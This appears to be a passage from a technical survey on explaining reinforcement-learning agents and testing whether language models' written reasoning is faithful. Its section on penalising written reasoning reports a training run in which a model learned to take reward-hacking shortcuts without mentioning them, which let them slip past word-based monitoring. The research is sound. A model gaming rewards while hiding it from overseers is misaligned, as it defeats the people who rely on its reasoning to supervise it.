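A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also an agent, whose actions are the words it writes. Its written reasoning may not explain its answer, because the model also receives the question as input and the answer may depend on the question directly. Changing the reasoning while holding the question fixed tests whether the reasoning has any influence on the answer.

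In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, a language model wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers inserted this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the inserted text contradicted the model's original position.

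Let $o$ be the model's original output and $o'$ its output after the insertion. Han and colleagues call the reasoning faithful if

$$\chi(o) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

Here $\chi = 1$ means that the output includes a reason for every change in its position, and $\kappa = 1$ means that the insertion changed the position in the model's reasoning or final answer.

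Suppose a model correctly answers 12, and the inserted reasoning contains an error that leads to 14. If the model continues from the error and answers 14, its reasoning counts as faithful, although the answer is wrong. If it continues towards 14 but then answers 12 without comment, it fails because $\chi(o') = 0$. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

Under the formula, a model that openly points out the slip and returns to 12 also fails, even though it has read the inserted text and explained why it rejected it. It fails because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed from the original. This probably does not account for most of the failures, since unexplained changes of position were the main cause and lack of influence a secondary one.

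Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of the outputs tested were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Among tasks, it was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where an error has to be corrected to reach a valid result, and highest for legal decisions (70%). Larger models were not always more faithful, as gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 32.1%. Accuracy was not significantly correlated with faithfulness (0.09) after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

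These results do not cover the strongest closed models, whose providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. The inserted text was also not written by the model, and a model that ignores such text might still rely on reasoning it wrote itself.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of two models that had gone through different training. The table shows the share of faithful outputs.

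| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitating worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered faithfulness in both models. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the reward depends mainly on the final answer and the format, so the model gets no extra reward for reasoning that agrees with its answer. But their explanation does not account for why reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo-7B's score.

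### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also act on the reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

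During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by how often it used words associated with them, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The fall of 61% is a poor measure of how much the model concealed. Suppose shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

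In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because a model can also learn those from the ordinary reward. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

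### When a stated reason is a cause

A written reason can influence an action and still be wrong about what caused it. For example, the lamp-reading version of the delivery robot might write "the door is open, so I will take the short route" whenever the lamp is on and the battery is full. If an analyst changed the sentence to say that the door is closed, the robot would take the long route. The sentence therefore affects the route, and the robot's reasoning would pass a test like RFEval. But the robot writes the sentence because the lamp is on, and would write it even if the door were closed.

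Finding this error requires changing the situation and observing both the reasoning and the action. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests in which researchers added a hint to a question and found that models that used the hint did not always mention it. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has omitted a cause, even if every step in it influenced the answer.

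The Google run also shows that training can remove a cause from the written reasoning without removing its influence on the action. A developer who wants to know whether a model takes a shortcut therefore has to test for it directly, for example by blocking the shortcut and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

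## Combining several partial explanations into one

Changing the delivery robot's inputs shows which ones its choice depends on, a forecast of its rewards shows what the choice is expected to bring, and clips of other trips show how the robot usually behaves. These partial explanations, or components, answer different questions, so it is natural to combine them.

Some methods produce explanations with several components. MeanRESP can look for causes among state features, rewards or transition probabilities, and CausalXRL produces both a global and a local graph. Researchers have also combined components from separate methods. To show that combining them helps, a study has to compare the combination with its best single component, because it is much easier to do better than no explanation.

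### Reward bars and heat maps

Reward decomposition, the starting point for Lu and colleagues' masks, is also a common component of combined explanations. The rewards of each type $c$, and the agent's separate values for them, add up to the totals:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Drawing the separate values as bars shows the trade-off behind the agent's choice. Suppose the robot's returns of 6 and 3 break down as follows:

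| Type of reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the parcel | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time taken | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Battery wear | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The robot takes the short route because the time it saves outweighs the extra wear. The bars don't show which readings led it to expect this, so Anderson, Dodge and colleagues added saliency maps in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They built a simple strategy game with six types of reward, in which the agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. To make the maps, their program changed one property of an object at a time, for example removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30%, and measured how much each bar changed.

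The researchers divided 124 students with no training in AI into four groups, which saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the agent's move and then saw the real move with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group with both components scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both for a significant improvement over no explanation. When they pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). However, they report no test of both components against the bars alone, so we can't tell whether adding the maps to the bars helped.

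The bars did reveal that the trained agent still expected losses from hitting friendly units, which its behaviour could not show. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit them, and its values still included the resulting losses although it no longer acted at random. Only eight students noticed these expected losses, and all of them had seen the bars. The maps may have helped students notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to dying, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen them. But about half of all students saw the maps, so seven or eight would be expected by chance.

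Seeing both components also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both made the least accurate predictions and the group with neither made the most accurate. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the sum of what the bars and the maps each added alone.

### Choosing which moments to show

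Every explanation of a single decision depends on somebody choosing which decision to explain. HIGHLIGHTS, a program that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, makes this choice automatically and produces a short film of the agent. It scores the importance of each state by the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The program works as follows:

1. Run the agent and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
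2. If the summary still has room, add a clip of the steps around that state.
3. If the summary is full, replace its least important clip whenever a more important state turns up.
4. After adding a clip, wait a set number of steps before adding another, so that clips don't overlap.

In the original version, a summary contained five clips of 40 steps each, chosen from 50 games.

For the delivery robot, the importance is 3 when the door is open and the battery is full, 4 when the door is closed, and 5 when the door is open and the battery is low. The last situation occurs on about five of every 50 trips. A summary of five clips could therefore consist entirely of those trips, and a viewer would conclude that the robot always takes the long route. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, makes this less likely by comparing each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary,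 so a less important but different situation can stay in the summary.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined these summaries with saliency maps. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received a large penalty when a ghost ate it. They divided 133 people into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and two saw clips chosen at random from the agent's play. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps. Participants identified the objects that mattered most to each agent, then judged which of two agents played better.

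| Clips shown | Average score for choosing objects | Better agent identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips helped with both tasks, but adding maps to them made almost no difference. With random clips, the maps may even have made people worse at choosing objects, but the study tested only for improvement, so it could not have confirmed this. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better than those who saw the clips alone (2.13 against 1.50), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088).

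Huber and colleagues suggest that people found the maps hard to follow in a moving video and did not know how to interpret them. One participant could not say whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or to concentrate on a small area. Huber and colleagues also randomised parts of the network to see whether the maps changed, and found that the maps did not properly distinguish between actions. Even a clearly presented map of this kind can therefore show where the agent gets its information, but not why it went left rather than right.

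In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with reward bars and the video with still images. Participants had to work out which type of reward each agent valued more, such as the reward for driving fast or for keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people took part in a highway study and 159 in a Pacman study. There were again four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, with or without the bars.

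The bars improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pacman, and only for people who did not see the bars. When people saw the bars, HIGHLIGHTS did not do significantly better than random moments in either study.

Septon and colleagues point to two cases where the combination may have helped with agents whose priorities were close in value, but neither shows a clear gain over the best single part. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS with bars judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for random moments with bars, and the margins of error overlapped. For a Pacman agent that valued ghosts only slightly more than pills, the combination scored 31% and HIGHLIGHTS alone scored 30%.

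Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task in this study, ranking types of reward, also favored the bars, because they show that ranking directly. A task about which readings the agent uses could give a different result.

The bar for ordinary pills can be the largest even though each pill is worth the least, because the maze contains many more pills than ghosts. What the bars mean also depends on how the agent learns the separate values. Septon and colleagues update each one individually. If each update is based on the next action that is best for that type of reward alone, the bars describe futures that cannot all happen together. They still add up to the total that determines the agent's choice, but they don't forecast what it will collect. Anderson and colleagues' training method avoids this problem by using the action the agent actually takes next, which is also why their agent's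 values include the losses from random actions.

### A graph of behaviour with alternatives attached

When components appear side by side, the viewer has to work out how they fit together. CAPS, a program by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, puts them into a single graph:

1. A user writes simple descriptions of possible situations, such as "moving right slowly", and the program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.
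2. The program groups similar states, choosing the number of groups by weighing accuracy against the size of the graph.
3. Each group becomes a node. The program labels it with the descriptions that fit most of its states, and draws arrows to show which actions lead to which other nodes, and how often.
4. The program marks the 10% of nodes where the agent is most certain of its action as critical.
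5. At a critical node, the program can force a different action and then let the policy continue. It reports how many steps the task would take and how likely the agent would be to fail.

In Mountain Car, for example, the graph shows that when the car is high on the left slope and still moving slowly to the left, the agent stops accelerating. The agent then needs about 47 more steps and almost never fails.

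Step 4 finds decisions the agent is certain about, but these decisions do not always matter. For example, an agent may always turn left at a junction where both turns reach the goal equally quickly. Step 5 can expose such cases, because forcing the agent to turn the other way would not change the result. For agents without action probabilities, CAPS instead measures the gap between the best and worst action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

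Liu and colleagues tested the graph on 163 online workers who saw a picture of the car. The workers had to find the matching node and then predict the agent's next action. Some received a graph made by Topin and Veloso's method or by an older method from Zahavy and colleagues, and some received no graph.

| Explanation | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 3% | – |
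| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but the detailed results support 70% and 16%. The difference is still large, but CAPS's word labels alone might explain it, since the other two graphs had none. The test also didn't include the forced actions, so it doesn't show whether combining them with the graph was useful.

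A second study did include them. About 50 students rated their confidence in understanding an agent, looked at its graph, asked up to three "what if" questions and then rated their confidence again. Confidence rose for 48% of them in Mountain Car and 29% in a simpler grid task, and fell for 18% and 20% respectively. The abstract again gives a higher figure, reporting a rise for 68.2%. Since no group saw the graph without asking questions, the graph alone could have caused the increase.

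### One predictor for each source of reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, combine rewards with the places they come from. Alongside the agent, they train an influence predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Here $r^c$ is the reward from source $c$. Unlike reward decomposition, this method leaves the agent unchanged. When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both paths and averages each predictor's values along them. It then turns the differences into a sentence, for example that going up passes through a region influenced by the stairs and going down feels safer.

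The formula takes the absolute value of the reward and uses the most influential action at each later step. For the stairs, $U_c$ therefore measures how quickly the agent could fall if it tried to, not how likely it is to fall. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' first experiment used $\gamma = 0.5$, so a penalty of 1 has an influence of 1 on the action that incurs it, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 two steps earlier. "Feels safer" means only that the path stays further from danger. An agent that never slips might have no reason to avoid the stairs, but the sentence would still mention them.

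In that experiment, 81 people predicted which way an agent would go around a wall. The researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each person's first guess, so that everyone's first guess was wrong and they had to learn from the explanation. Of the 21 people who received these explanations, 18 got both of their next two predictions right, compared with 14 of 21 who saw the average value of each path, 12 of 19 who saw a heat map of values, and 11 of 20 who received no explanation. Only the difference between the people who received these explanations and those who received none was significant.

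The new explanations also showed which objects were dangerous. This was the information people needed, and with the other explanations they had to work it out themselves. A fairer comparison would have used ordinary reward bars labelled with the same objects.

Adding the influence of the goal and subtracting that of the dangers gave the agent's actual action 72% of the time, so the predictors do not fully account for its choices. A second experiment used 15 predictors in Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, and their combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3%. This close match is less impressive because those predictors learned from the agent's actual actions, and separate values for the same policy should add up to its total value. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no results from people for Crafter.

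### A language model with a simulator

A language model can also join the components, by deciding what to test and then writing up the results. This is how AXIS works, the system for explaining self-driving cars that Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, developed. The language model can send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

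| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| ADD | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| REMOVE | Runs the scene without a chosen vehicle |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out given manoeuvres from a given time |
| WHAT | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The procedure has five steps:

1. The user asks a question, and the program turns the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text.
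2. The language model chooses a query, or replies that it is done.
3. The simulator goes back to the relevant moment, makes the change and lets the other vehicles react.
4. The program turns the result into text, including the rewards of the car in question, and the language model writes a provisional explanation.
5. After at most ten rounds, the language model writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

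In one scene, another car cuts in and the self-driving car changes lanes. The self-driving car stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented the other car's manoeuvre and when it removed that car. The earlier program CEMA lacked such direct tests and ranked causes by how well they predicted the lane change. Still, the language model's explanation can go beyond what the tests support. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle. The two tests show that the car would not have changed lanes without the other vehicle, but other conditions, such as a free lane to move into, may also have been needed.

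Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes, with up to three questions per scene. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for preference (a mixture of completeness, satisfaction, trust and detail) and for correctness compared with an expert's answer. It also used the explanation to choose the car's goal and next action from four options. Each cell below gives the score without the simulator, followed by the score with AXIS.

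| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

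Correctness rose for all five models, but preference and action accuracy fell for three. Most of the changes in accuracy are too small to be reliable. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.1, so if the two sets of answers were independent, the difference between the accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than a gain of 0.14. The accuracies are consistent with 22 questions in total, in which case that gain comes from three questions.

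Llama shows the clearest gain in action accuracy. But its explanations without the simulator had lowered the judge's accuracy from 0.53 with no explanation to 0.27, so AXIS mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost.

The way the researchers selected explanations also favours AXIS. The models usually stopped after about five rounds, and the table uses the round with the best combined score for preference and correctness. The version without the simulator had no rounds to choose from. Even if five explanations differed only by luck, the best would score more than one standard deviation above average. A real user could not make this selection, because the correctness score requires the expert's answer. The researchers had also used three of the ten scenes to decide what information to put in the prompts. Preference fell for three models even with the best round selected, which suggests that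 the judge really did like their explanations less.

It may not have been a good judge of what people want. It often gave low marks to explanations that left out exact times and distances, details that many people would consider unnecessary. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

They also argue that DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correctness because it used WHATIF and REMOVE too little. But it also had the lowest correctness without the simulator, and AXIS improved it more than it improved GPT-4.1. A better test would give the same model access to different sets of queries.

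### When components disagree

Combining components can bring contradictions to light. Taking a vote does not settle them, because several methods that rely on the same logs can make the same mistake. Averaging their scores has the same weakness. It is better to find out why they disagree:

1. Write down exactly what each component explains, including the foil, and whether it concerns one decision or the whole policy.
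2. Check that the components use the same variables. If one list is missing a variable, add it and run that component again.
3. If the components answer different questions, keep both answers and label them.
4. If they answer the same question, trust a direct test over an estimate. If nobody has run such a test, run one.
5. Check that the test changed only what it was meant to change, and repeat it if chance affects the outcome.
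6. Report whatever remains unresolved.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route with the door open, the battery full and the lamp on. One program estimates Shapley values, filling in unknown readings using data from past trips. Its list contains only the battery and the lamp, and it gives most of the credit to the lamp. A second program changes the robot's readings to compute responsibility, and assigns none to the lamp.

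| Method | Door | Battery | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, door not on the list | – | 0.145 | 0.405 |
| Shapley values, door on the list | 0.240 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both programs explain the same decision but use different variables. Adding the door to the first program's list halves the lamp's score. The lamp still scores higher than the battery, although the robot never uses the lamp.

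The Shapley values and responsibility still disagree because they measure different things. The Shapley values measure how much each reading helps to predict the robot's route, and the lamp helps because it usually matches the door. Responsibility depends on what the robot would do if a reading changed. The owner wants to know why the robot chose the short route, so responsibility is the relevant measure.

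Three readings with two values each have only eight combinations, so the analyst can then test all eight directly and confirm that the lamp never matters.

Real agents have too many inputs for this, but a bright area on a saliency map can suggest which input to change first. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for this kind of exploration, and it is still their main use, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

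Some explanations seem to contradict each other only because they answer different questions. For Yau and colleagues' overcautious blackjack agent, the belief map and a simulation give different risks. Both are correct, because the belief map describes what the agent expects and the simulation describes what would happen.

Even two direct tests can disagree. If a robot reads only the low-battery warning, draining its battery can change its route, while editing the battery percentage reading does not. The analyst should then report that the charge affects the robot's route via the warning and not via the percentage reading.

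The original robot's owner could receive this answer: "The robot took the short route because the door was open and the battery was full. The lamp usually matches the door, but switching the lamp does not change the route. Nobody has tested what the robot does when its door sensor fails."

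## Checking an explanation against the agent's behaviour

The answer given to the robot's owner could still be wrong. We can check it by using it to predict what the robot will do, for example that the robot will go the long way if the door is closed, and then comparing the predictions with what the robot does.

Some tests accept many more false explanations than others. The weakest checks only whether the explanation predicts the agent's actions in logs that were not used to build it. A harder test uses the explanation to choose actions in place of the agent. A still harder one checks whether the explanation predicts how the agent will respond to a change that does not appear in the logs. In the most demanding test, researchers plant a known cause in an agent and check whether the method finds it.

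One false explanation of the delivery robot's behaviour is that it takes the short route if the lamp is on and the battery is full. The table compares this lamp rule with the robot's real rule and with always taking the long route.

| Test | Lamp rule | Real rule | Always "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the robot's route on logged trips | 96% | 100% | 60% |
| Return per trip when the rule drives | 4.06 | 4.2 | 3 |
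| Matches the robot's route with the lamp set at random | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Return per trip when the rule drives, lamp set at random | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3 |

The lamp rule mispredicts the robot only when the battery is full and the lamp is wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of ordinary trips. If somebody sets the lamp by flipping a coin, the lamp is wrong half the time and the rule fails on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of trips, which is no better than always guessing "long".

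### Predicting logged actions

Researchers often call the share of matching actions fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, and $S$ is the set of test situations. These should come from whole episodes that played no part in building the surrogate, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly copies of each other.

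A fidelity score means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial rule. *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents partly through a graph of their behaviour, reports that the graph matched the agent's actions 63.4% of the time at best. On the delivery robot, a rule that ignores every reading would score 60%. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures for CausalXRL are more informative because they are reported alongside those of two simpler models.

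Logs can sometimes show that a rule is false if one checks the right cases. The lamp rule is wrong on every logged trip where the battery is full and the lamp is wrong, about 40 trips in 1,000. These failures are easy to miss in an overall score of 96%, so it is better to score rival explanations on the cases where they disagree.

Averages can also hide the decisions that matter most. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent is rewarded for going up on green and penalised for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, right or down at random.

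One summary of this agent merges red with yellow, which loses nothing that affects the reward. Another merges green with yellow, which blurs the only rewarded decision. The second summary is worse, but it scores better on average uncertainty about the next action, at 0.95 bits compared with 1.15 for the first (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin flip). This happens because the green light is too rare to affect the average much. The paper gives different figures, 0.71 and 0.89, but they rank the summaries the same way.

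### Letting the explanation act

A surrogate fitted to logs learns by imitation, so it can predict the logged actions well but act badly when put in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't stop for pedestrians.

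De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). In their own tests, they printed the previous action on the screen in Pong. This lowered both the imitator's prediction error on held-out data and its score in the game.

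Letting the surrogate act exposes the brake-light mistake because the surrogate's actions change what it sees next. This test is much weaker for the lamp rule. The robot's actions don't affect how often the lamp matches the door, so the rule loses only 3% of the return.

Several studies have applied this test to policy graphs. Like the graphs that CAPS draws, policy graphs describe situations with simple statements, such as "the pole is falling left", and record what the agent does in each. Such a graph can be used as an agent that looks up the current situation and takes the recorded action.

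Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao checked explanations this way for 105 agents that balance a pole on a cart (*Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, 2021). Their first graphs used ten statements from earlier work, and the pole often fell when these graphs controlled the cart. The statements could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving. With two statements added for this case, the graphs balanced the pole about as well as the agents. People had read explanations from the earlier graphs without noticing that anything was missing.

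The team compared five ways of choosing actions:

| Who chooses the action | Runs in which the pole stayed up |
|---|---|
| The trained agent | 78.65% |
| The policy graph | 78.16% |
| Either of these two, at random each step | 72.95% |
| The trained agent or a random action, at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

The two controls with random actions show that bad actions lower the score on this task, so the mixture of agent and graph could not have scored 73% if the graph's actions were often harmful.

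The nearly equal averages in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the graphs did better than the agents trained for up to 40,000 steps and so must have done worse than some of the others. On individual runs, the cart's movement under the agent and under the graph had a correlation of only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph describes the general strategy but may not explain a particular run.

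Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues repeated the test in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. In one kitchen, neither agent can reach everything, so they have to cooperate. The original pair's return was 108. The researchers replaced one agent with policy graphs, each using a different description of the situation.

| What the graph describes | Uncertainty about the next action | Return compared with the original |
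|---|---|---|
| Own item, pots, directions to objects | 1.70 bits | −108 |
| The same, plus what the partner is holding | 1.57 bits | −108 |
| The same as the first, plus where the partner is | 1.65 bits | +0.6 |
| All of these | 1.49 bits | +8.6 |

(The paper's formula subtracts in the other direction, but a change equal to the whole original return must be a loss.) Knowing what the partner holds made the next action easier to predict than knowing where the partner is, so a test of prediction alone would have chosen the wrong graph. When the graphs acted as agents, the one without the partner's position earned no reward, while the one with it matched the original agent's return.

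A surrogate that outperforms the agent can also be a sign that the explanation is wrong. Suppose a robot reads the lamp, but an explanation says it uses only the door and the battery. A surrogate following that explanation would earn 4.2 per trip, compared with the robot's 4.06, because the explanation leaves out the robot's faulty use of the lamp. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues likewise treat such outperformance as a reason for doubt.

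A model built to explain an agent can perform better or worse than the agent itself. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) compared graphs that always take the agent's most common action with graphs that choose each action as often as the agent did. The first type consistently outperformed the original agents in two Overcooked kitchens but failed in a third. The second type followed the originals more closely, so the paper recommends it for explanations. In the SILVER study, a decision tree outperformed the MsPacman policy it was meant to explain.

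The Overcooked description allows over 37 million situations, so the graphs also need a rule for those they have not recorded. In these situations, the surrogate either copies the action from a nearby recorded situation or acts at random. The surrogate's return therefore depends partly on this rule, and evaluators should count how often it is used.

### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation can be tested only if it rules something out. Atrey and colleagues quote a published claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot it. They could not say what observation would show this to be false. They recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour follows. A testable version might be that the agent will shoot just as often if an enemy takes the diver's place, and less often if that place is empty.

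The most useful change is one about which rival explanations disagree. De Haan and colleagues find such cases automatically. Let $G$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs a policy may use. They train a single network on many random choices of $G$:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\ G]\big)$$

Here $X \odot G$ is the situation with the unmarked inputs set to zero. Each $G$ gives a candidate policy, and the program searches for situations where the candidates disagree most. It then queries the expert for the action to take in those situations and keeps the candidates that agree with the answers.

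One can explain a trained agent by running the same queries on its policy, which returns an action instantly. The robot's three readings give eight candidate explanations, and one query with the door open, the battery full and the lamp off would distinguish "door and battery" from "lamp and battery".

In Pong, agents track the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. Heat maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so they are consistent with both this shortcut and the intended strategy of following the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, distinguish the two strategies by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball approaches the agent. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, such a change would not affect an agent that follows the ball, but one that follows the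 paddle would miss.

A lower score after a change could also mean that the game got harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that make games easier or leave their difficulty alone, such as stopping all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. They checked this with 128 people, who adapted easily. Every type of agent they tested performed worse across about 30 variations of 17 games. This is strong evidence that the agents depend on details people can ignore. A drop in score identifies the detail only if the variation changes just one thing, as the motionless opponent nearly does.

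*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common general-purpose check. Researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. They can also remove the other features or states, which should make little difference. For the delivery robot, freezing the door reading at "open" lowers the return from 4.2 to 2.6, and freezing the battery reading at "full" lowers it to 3.7. Freezing the lamp reading doesn't change the return, so the lamp rule fails the check.

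Changing a supposed cause can alter the agent's actions without altering its return, so the tester should record both. A real cause can also appear to have no effect if a second cause is enough to produce the same behaviour, as when the robot's door is closed and its battery is low. The tester then has to change both causes before concluding anything about either.

### Recovering a planted cause

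Each of these tests checks a single explanation. To check a method before trusting it on an agent that nobody understands, one can try it on agents whose behaviour has known causes. Kekić and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial models with known solutions, though a trained agent with a planted cause is closer to ordinary use.

For the delivery robot, an engineer could write ten policies that read the door and ten that read the lamp, and give them to the method without labels. A method that guessed at random would get about ten right, and would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Half the policies should not read the lamp because, if all twenty did, a method that always named the lamp would get a perfect score.

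If the agent is trained, one also has to confirm that it learned to use the planted cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* adds eight features to the pole-balancing task that reveal the best action during training and become noise afterwards. An agent that could see these features scored 416 while they worked and 15 once they were noise, so it relied on them. Another agent, which never received them, scored 500 both times. A good explanation method should give the extra features high importance for the first agent and none for the second.

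The survey did not use this pair to test its own explanation method. That experiment used the ordinary pole-balancing task and a lunar lander, and compared the method's scores only with random ones. The method learns to predict the next state, $s' = f(s,a)$, and scores each feature by how strongly it affects the prediction:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial f(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|\right]$$

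The main result is that these scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did (96% less for the pole and 68% less for the lander). Random scores are a very weak baseline because they are unstable by design. A program that gave every feature the same score in every state would have zero variance, and so would beat both the random scores and these ones on this measure.

A more basic problem is that the formula contains the task's physics but not the policy. The method ranked the pole's angle first, which is right for the physics of balancing a pole, but an agent that ignored the angle would receive much the same ranking. The experiment shows that the model predicts the task accurately, but does not test whether the scores explain the agent's behaviour.

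### Controls

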